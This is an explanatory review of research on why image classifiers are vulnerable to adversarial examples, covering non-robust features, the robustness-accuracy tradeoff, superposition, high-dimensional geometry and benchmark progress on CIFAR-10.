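In one version they chose the target classes at random. In another they always gave each class the label of the next one on the list, so all birds became "cats" and all cats became "deer". They also ran both versions on photographs of nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

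| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks did far better, although almost every label they trained on looks wrong to a person.

The same team describes a possible loophole in the random version in its reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a clearly visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. The random labels are unrelated to this feature at first. After the attack, the feature averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", and a network could learn the correct rule from that small difference.

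The fixed rule closes this loophole because the visible features point to the wrong answer. A new network that relied on shape would classify an ordinary cat as a deer. If it classifies the cat correctly, it must have learned to do so from the altered birds, which are labelled "cat" and have nothing catlike about them except PGD's changes.

Non-robust features would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

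The result extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version on five sets of small medical images. The new networks did better than chance on all five. They reached 59% on tissue images, where guessing would get 11%, and 82% at detecting pneumonia, where guessing would get 50%.

### Removing the patterns from the data

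Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set without non-robust features. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Patterns that the first network ignored should then no longer have any systematic connection with the labels. They trained a new network on these images without adversarial training.

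| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adjusted images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The attacks here are limited by the overall size of the change they make to an input. Changing only the training data made the network much more robust, so the vulnerability can't come entirely from the training method. But the network was still far less robust than one trained on attacks.

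Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even wider gap when they repeated the experiment with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Robust accuracy was 2.0% for the network trained on adjusted images and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks exploited patterns that other networks had also learned, rather than arbitrary flaws. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, which ordinary training picks up again. If so, developers can't make a network robust by cleaning a dataset once and then training on it as usual.

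### Flaws that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Each step of the attack pushes one network towards the wrong class and ten others, trained from different random starting values, towards the correct class. The resulting images fool the attacked network and almost no others. Nakkiran then used these images in the fixed-rule experiment.

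| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

An accuracy of 2.5% is worse than guessing, because the network learned the rule a person would have learned from those images. It labelled ordinary pictures as the next class on the list 75.9% of the time, for example labelling cats as deer.

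Nakkiran also produced flaws in a network trained on data that contained no fragile patterns. Every image was entirely black or white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple rule can classify these images correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained the network on 10,000 of them until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change the network's output on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile later, as its decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels, which is the problem that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes.

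Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and said they had never meant to rule out flaws, which can come from fitting noise or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They considered flaws the more hopeful explanation, because if flaws were the only cause, better training methods might remove adversarial examples as a side effect. Useful patterns won't disappear this way, because ordinary training favours anything that predicts the label.

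### How often attacks exploit each weakness

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks rely on flaws. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting values. If an altered image also changes the other networks' combined output, the attack probably used a pattern that all the networks learned from the data. If that output hardly changes, the attack probably exploited a flaw in the attacked network. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes.

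| Limit per pixel value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Flaws matter most when the attacker can make only very small changes. When larger changes are allowed, PGD nearly always uses shared patterns. Adversarial training raised the average change needed to reverse those patterns about fourfold, from 0.013 to 0.051 of the brightness range.

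Adversarial training also protected against flaws. At 5/255, the ordinary network kept 0.7% accuracy under attack, while the adversarially trained one kept 78.8%. Successful attacks that exploited flaws must therefore have become much rarer, even though they made up a larger share of the attacks that still worked. So even if each flaw is arbitrary, training on attacks can remove many flaws that those attacks did not exploit.

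One possible reason is that flaws tend to be narrow. Crawford and colleagues made examples with Nakkiran's method and applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes. The network then gave about 86% of them their original label again, but it still mislabelled about 95% of ordinary PGD examples. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its internal values hardly raise the loss. At a limit of 3/255, this reduced the share of flaws from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the shared patterns were as easy to reverse as before.

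The comparison networks have the same design and training data as the attacked one, so they may share its flaws, and this way of counting would treat a flaw common to all of them as a useful pattern. The relabelling experiment is a better test of usefulness, and it gave a similar result. Under the fixed rule, a new network trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 33.4% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for one trained on examples made with Nakkiran's method.

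### The cost in clean accuracy

If non-robust features are useful, a network that ignores them should misclassify ordinary images more often. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.25% to 90.83%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a simple task in which such a loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

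Each input has a label y of 1 or −1 and consists of one strong value and d weak ones. The strong value equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each weak value is η · y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak value is almost useless for predicting y, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average nearly always has the same sign as y. When y is 1, an attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can move that average from about 0.03 to −0.03, while the strong value barely changes.

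| | Strong value alone | Average of the weak values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 95% | 0.1% |

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy on that distribution.

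The reason is that the strong value is wrong for 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier that errs on 1% of inputs can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so when the strong and weak values conflict, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by reversing their weak values. The classifier will then be right on at most 20% of those inputs, which is 19% of all inputs (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19).

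More data would help in the two-class task of Schmidt and colleagues but not in this one, where the classifier would face the same difficulty even with complete information about the data. This task assumes that no rule is both robust and nearly perfect, which may not be true of photographs, since people easily recognise slightly altered ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe another simple task in which a perfect and robust rule exists, but ordinary training learns a fragile one. There, adversarial training finds the better rule without losing accuracy. The accuracy loss that researchers measure on real images could therefore be partly a limitation of current methods.

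Accuracy on clean images can also overstate how useful the fragile patterns are. In medical experiments by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the researchers added blur, noise and other distortions to the test images, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the normally trained one 24.89%. Adversarial training improved accuracy on distorted images in four of the five datasets. The distortions were artificial, so images from a different hospital might give different results.

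Non-robust features may mislead networks even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of standard test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to such features. It also describes a 2023 objection that these features are shortcuts, useful only when a network learns from labels.

### Shape and texture

One common suggestion is that these patterns are textures. The standard test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with an elephant's skin. A network's shape score is the number of times it names the shape, divided by the number of times it names either the shape or the texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that most vision networks score about 20–30%, while its 22-billion-parameter network follows shape almost as often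 as people do.

The large network's design, as well as its size, contributes to the improvement. It is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, whereas convolutional networks build up their analysis from small patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), a transformer with 22 million adjustable values had a higher shape score than a convolutional network with 23 million.

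Some evidence suggests that reliance on shape correlates with robustness. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 vision models on 106 measures of performance and similarity to biological vision. Average similarity was only weakly related to robust accuracy, but measures concerning shape and texture were among the best predictors. This correlation doesn't show that training a network to rely on shape would protect it from the usual attacks, partly because the attacks in the study could change each pixel value by at most 1/255.

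The test itself is also in doubt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the standard test images. People often disagreed about the textures too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original finding altogether, based on tests that suppress particular features.

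Even a reliable shape score would be indirect evidence about adversarial examples. A network that recognises an elephant by its skin may still resist them, because the skin is plainly visible and a tiny change to each pixel may not disguise it. A network that usually follows shape can still be vulnerable to thousands of faint cues that add up, like the weak values in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The results for large transformers make it more plausible that their mistakes will look less strange to people, but don't show that these mistakes will be hard to find.

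### Features stored in overlapping directions

A more recent proposal is that adversarial examples arise partly from how networks store features. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, and a network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 numbers can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other. Networks can store many more than 20 features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

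This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1. An attacker who activates each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to "gibbon". The change would look like noise to a person, because the 100 features may have nothing to do with gibbons or with each other.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, the way a network packs features together, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. On this account, the features can be useful even though the packing is flawed. Gorton and Lewis think superposition also explains why networks can learn from relabelled attacks, since the attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

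Gorton and Lewis's main evidence comes from small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a real image network, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, by training a second program to separate the network's activity into features. The separation worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

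Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the true class can always be calculated, even after an attack. When a small network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the classes overlapped, and attacks succeeded with changes close to those predicted from the overlaps. The experiment may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the data left networks free to arrange their features in different ways, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

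The link was weaker in more realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and measured how well overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that much of the evidence from trained networks relies on indirect measurements.

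If superposition turns out to be a major cause of adversarial examples, a robust network would have to either store fewer features, which could lower its clean accuracy, or be larger so that it could store the same number with less overlap. That would give Christiano another reason to expect robust networks to be larger, and the loss of clean accuracy would depend on the size of the network as well as on the data.

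## How high-dimensional geometry leaves room for new examples

Networks can have adversarial examples even when the data contain no textures, wrong labels or ambiguous cases. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer sphere has radius 1.3, so the correct label is always clear, even after an attack has moved a point along its sphere.

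The simplest of their networks can only learn a boundary shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Along suitable axes, it calculates

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are learned numbers. A score below 1 means "inner" and a score above 1 means "outer". To be right everywhere, the network needs every α to lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet 325 of its 500 α's were outside this range. There were therefore points on the spheres that it got wrong.

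The network can be this accurate because a random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the score depends almost entirely on the average α. Suppose half the α's are 1.2 and half are 0.4. All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8, so a typical inner point scores 0.8 and a typical outer point scores 0.8 × 1.69, or about 1.35. The network classifies both correctly, and the chance of an error on a random point is less than one in a trillion.

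An inner point with more than three-quarters of its squared length in the first half of the coordinates scores above 1, so it is misclassified. A typical point has half its squared length there, and an attacker only has to move it by about 0.26 to cause an error. By comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

Increasing the training data to 50 million points solved the problem for this network, which then learned every α correctly. A more conventional network with two hidden layers, also trained on 50 million points, made no errors in 20 million tests. But an attack that could only move points along their sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random inner points. The same attack found none in versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions.

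Gilmer and colleagues also started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Ordinary training rewards higher confidence on typical points, even if this makes the network wrong on points that will almost never occur.

### Why rare errors can be close to almost every point

On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points are close to the equator, whichever direction counts as "up". On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below the equator. Suppose a classifier's errors all lie in a cap around the north pole. The table shows how far a point on the equator is from the edge of the cap.

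| Share of the sphere inside the cap | Distance in 3 dimensions | Distance in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 1.41 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.41 | 0.27 |

A cap is also the best case for the defender, because of all error regions of a given size, it is the farthest on average from the other points on the sphere. This result is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the property that Bubeck and Sellke used in their law of robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) traces such results back to the fact that, of all flat shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest boundary.

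Any classifier that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere has errors within about 0.1 of a typical point, whatever the training method. Increasing the distance from a typical point to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.27 requires making errors ten million times rarer.

Gilmer and colleagues measured three networks of very different sizes at many stages of training. The average distance to an error was always close to the maximum possible for the network's error rate. At least for this task, this is some evidence against blaming adversarial examples on unusually irregular boundaries, since no other boundary with the same error rate could have put errors much farther away.

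The same geometry makes the errors hard to find by chance. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient-based attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to five times as large as the successful attack. The networks misclassified only about 2.6% of these images under any of these changes. With random changes up to ten times as large as the attack, the figure was 41%. For one standard network on ImageNet, which has larger images, it was only 2.5% even at ten times the size.

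Sutton and colleagues proved that when a point is near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change moves it across the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. A developer who tests a network with random noise could therefore conclude that the network is very stable even though almost every image has an error nearby.

### When adversarial examples are inevitable

Photographs don't lie on spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, which form a high-dimensional cube. They considered any classifier that gives every point in the cube a label, and any class that it assigns to at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an overall distance ε, with probability at least

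1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, relative to the density of images spread evenly over it. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.97%. An ε of 1 is a small change for a CIFAR-10-sized image, since changing each of its 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an overall distance of about 1.7.

But the result depends heavily on U. Suppose the images in a class are spread evenly over half the range of each value. U is then 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε exceeds about 18. Two random points in the cube are only about 23 apart, so a change of 18 is enough to replace most of the image. Real photographs are far more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

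The theorem is also weak for the usual threat model, which limits the change to each value separately. For example, a rule might assign an image to one of two classes according to whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. If images are spread evenly over the cube, an attacker limited to 8/255 per value can change the answer for only about 6% of them. Shafahi and colleagues note that, because of examples like this, the theorem cannot be made much stronger.

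The paper mentions other possible ways around this limit. A classifier may answer "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker can still push good images into that region. Adversarial examples may also exist but take too much computation to find.

Whether the theorem's conclusion holds for real images depends on how concentrated they are. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that most of its examples lie in a small part of the space.

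Other researchers have tried to measure the limit directly by searching for an error region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within the perturbation limit of it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) did this and concluded that the impossibility theorems were no reason to give up on more robust classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved the search and, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raised the robust accuracy that the geometry is known to allow from about 82% to more than 93%. The geometry of the images therefore can't explain most of the failures of current networks, although this result doesn't show that any training method can find a classifier that robust.

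Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on handwritten digits. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to that region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3.

The number of pixels alone does not determine how easily a network can be fooled. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible robustness stays the same if the allowed change is scaled up with the image. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as CIFAR-10 pictures, but networks trained on them were far harder to fool than networks trained on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

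This also qualifies the linear cat-and-dog example, in which the attacker's advantage grew with the size of the picture. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the original score normally grows just as fast. With four times as many pixels, the attack can shift the score four times as far, but the cat's original score is also about four times as high. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller.

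High-dimensional geometry therefore explains how a rare error can be close to nearly every input, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs do so much worse than the geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that these geometric limits probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

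### Boundaries that tilt

Real images are concentrated in a small part of the space, which makes robust classifiers possible but leaves networks with little guidance about the rest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that when low-dimensional data lie in a high-dimensional space, adversarial examples can be constructed in many directions away from the data.

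Tanay and Griffin describe how a boundary can go wrong in these directions. Suppose each input has two values. The first, A, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second, B, is almost constant and never differs from zero by more than 0.001. The rules "A is above 0" and "A + 20B is above 0" both classify all the data correctly. An attacker has to lower A by 1 to make the first rule misclassify a cat, but can fool the second by lowering B by slightly more than 0.05, because the second boundary is tilted so far that it passes very close to the data.

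Tilting the boundary has almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the inputs, but it reduces the distance from the boundary to a typical class centre by a factor of more than six. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a penalty on large weights kept the tilt small, while too weak a penalty produced strong adversarial examples.

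Adversarial training should correct this kind of error. If developers add cats with B lowered to −0.1, the tilted rule scores those cats −1 and misclassifies them, so training reduces the weight on B. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt in this way. It reports that attacks on adversarially trained networks change images in directions closer to those in which real images vary.

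An image has thousands of directions like B, and stored examples may cover only a few of them, which is another reason to make new examples. But tilt can't explain all adversarial examples, because the errors in the spheres experiment lay on the spheres, where the training data came from.

### Perceptual manifolds

A perceptual manifold is the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. The manifold for "cat" should contain photographs of cats, but it may also contain images that look like pure noise to people. A hypothesis put forward in March 2026 is that this set extends in so many directions that it passes close to almost every image. If so, an attacker could make the network classify almost any picture of a dog as a cat by changing the picture only slightly.

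Nobody can list every image in the set, so the researchers behind the hypothesis collected samples by search:

1. Start with an image in which every pixel value is random.
2. Follow the gradient towards the chosen class, as in PGD but with no perturbation limit, until the network's confidence passes a threshold.
3. Save the image and start again from new noise, for up to a million samples.

They then estimated the number of dimensions of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the ratio is

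(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance. If one direction has a variance of 9 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the ratio is only 18²/90 = 3.6, because half of the total variance is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates the dimension of a set from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first is 1 in 2^d. That is one in four for two dimensions and about one in a thousand for ten. The method needs an enormous number of samples when d is large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

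For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the manifold of a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Natural images had about 10 by the participation ratio and 24 by the other method. Among 18 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions, but the most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250, averaged over the classes.

All the samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise, and their manifolds had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. These came from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

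The pattern also held for ImageNet, where a standard network's manifolds had more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural images had about 20. CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, confidently matched noise to "a photo of a bedroom" and, just as confidently, to a string of random letters.

### How dimension affects distance

To explain why more dimensions should bring a manifold closer, the researchers modelled it as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a randomly placed centre, inside a space with D dimensions. Let R be the typical half-width of the ellipsoid, calculated as the square root of the average squared half-width. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

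(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

The first term is the distance in directions where the ellipsoid has no width. Each such direction contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance remaining in directions where the ellipsoid has width, because the image may lie beyond its edge.

With D = 3,072, the formula gives:

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid (d) | Typical half-width (R) | Expected squared distance |
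|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 509 |
| 20 | 20 | 509 |
| 3,060 | 1 | 468 |
| 3,060 | 20 | 9 |

A high-dimensional ellipsoid is close to most images only if it is also wide. Even when d equals D, so that the first term is zero, the distance is zero only if the half-width R is at least √(3,072/6), or about 22.6. If R were 1, the squared distance would still be 468. The number of dimensions alone therefore can't explain why adversarial examples are so close.

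The researchers also measured the distances by recording how far the search moved each noise image. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances and a similar ranking of the networks. This fits the idea that manifolds with more dimensions are also wider. However, the model can't give a squared distance above 3,072/6 = 512, so it is only a rough guide. The search may also miss the nearest point, which would make the measured distances too large.

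### Whether high dimension causes the weakness

The correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that high-dimensional manifolds cause adversarial examples. Adversarial training may make networks robust in some other way and lower the manifolds' dimension as a side effect. None of the networks had been trained specifically to have lower-dimensional manifolds. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly and see whether robust accuracy rises.

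The confidence threshold may also explain part of the pattern. Robust networks are usually less confident, even when they are right. In the ImageNet experiments, the threshold was 80%, but robust networks were typically only 60–70% confident on photographs they classified correctly. The same threshold therefore selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network than for an ordinary one, and this set could be smaller for that reason alone.

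A more basic problem with the comparison with people is that the network's set comes from a search through all possible images, while the human set consists of ordinary photographs. A critic of the work points out that people still recognise a cat under a thin layer of noise. Since the noise can vary in every direction, the set of images that people would call a cat technically has the maximum number of dimensions too. When the critic added noise that left the object recognisable, both methods gave estimates of about 250, close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

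The critic also found that the estimates for networks depend on where the search starts. When the search started from plain-coloured images instead of noise, the participation ratio fell to about 3. And a set can have many dimensions but little volume, as a collection of very thin tubes would, so a high dimension doesn't show that the network accepts exponentially more images than people do.

Another method gives similarly high figures without measuring how the samples spread out. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, searched random flat slices of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images for images that a network assigns to a given class. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane usually meet, because 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines usually miss each other. Similarly, if slices need at least k dimensions to meet the set of images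 assigned to a class, that set has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − k. Fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so every set had an effective dimension above 3,000. The source of the starting images made no difference.

These results support the claim that ordinary networks accept images in almost every part of the space. But Fort and colleagues also found that networks with *higher*-dimensional sets handled corrupted images better. Both findings can be true, because resisting ordinary corruption is different from resisting an attack, but a lower dimension isn't a sign of a better network in every respect.

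Networks confidently classify as cats some images that look like noise to everyone. This is the strongest evidence that networks and people classify images differently, and it is simpler than any estimate of dimension. Adversarial training at 8/255 doesn't train the network on these images, because they are too far from any photograph to be given its label.

### Random networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights usually have adversarial examples. For a given input, one gradient step changes the network's answer with probability at least 95%. The step's length doesn't grow with the size of the input, so the change is relatively smaller for larger images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had shown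 only that such examples exist, and at a greater distance from the original input.

The networks in the proof have two classes and choose between them by whether the output is positive or negative. The argument is easiest to follow for an attacker who takes many tiny steps. With high probability, three things are true:

- The output for the original input is no larger than some constant a, whether positive or negative.
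- The gradient at that input has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long along the attacker's whole path. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2C/3) × (2a/C) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign.

The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it.

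"Most" in the title means most choices of random values, and training finds very unusual ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show that trained networks are fragile, just as a random network's inability to recognise cats doesn't show that trained networks can't recognise them. It does show that networks are fragile before training, so robustness has to come from training. There are also proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks, but these are much simpler than the networks people use for photographs.

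### The comparison with human vision

Human vision is good evidence against explaining adversarial examples by the number of input values alone. A person looking at a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat receives the same 3,072 values as a network, but still sees a cat after an attack that fools the network. This is weaker evidence against the theorems, because they also depend on how concentrated the images are and how often the classifier is wrong, and people may make fewer errors near ordinary photographs.

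People may also be less robust than they seem. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which attacks on robust networks changed what people saw, with an overall change to each image of at most 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the greatest possible difference between images of that size is about 388. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people's judgments, so human vision also has directions in which it is unusually sensitive. But a change of 30 is large by the standards of adversarial training. Changing every value in such an image by 8/255 gives an overall change of only about 12.

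That experiment probably underestimates how easily people can be fooled, because the researchers had to calculate their attacks on artificial networks and hope they would also work on people. Nobody can yet calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, which PGD requires. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a system can resist the attacks that fool current networks, but nobody has tested it with attacks calculated from its own gradient.

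## How much more data, model size and computing power have helped

Christiano predicted in 2018 that adversarial training would probably work for slightly altered images, given a large enough network and enough data. CIFAR-10 is the best benchmark for checking this, because researchers have increased network size and the amount of training data for years while keeping the same test images and the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

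### The record

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' main network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. RobustBench lists 59.53% for a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues passed 70% by training on computer-generated images, and Peng and colleagues did slightly better by changing the network's design. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on more generated images. *MeanSparse* (2024) improved the result without further training, by adding a step to the finished network that removes small variations in its internal features. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) came close with a transformer.

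| Result | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 45.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 59.53% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 2023 | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* | 2024 | 75.28% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues | 2025 | 74.97% |

The 2017 figure is for a 20-step PGD attack, and the others are for AutoAttack, which is usually harder to resist. The table therefore slightly understates the improvement. The *MeanSparse* figure is a little less certain than the others because *MeanSparse* flattens small variations, which can also hide the gradient from an attacker.

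Progress has since slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard for this threat model. In July 2026, the highest accuracy under attack among them was still 75.28%, and none of the models was newer than 2024. After almost a decade of work, an attacker can still make the best of these networks fail on about a quarter of the test images.

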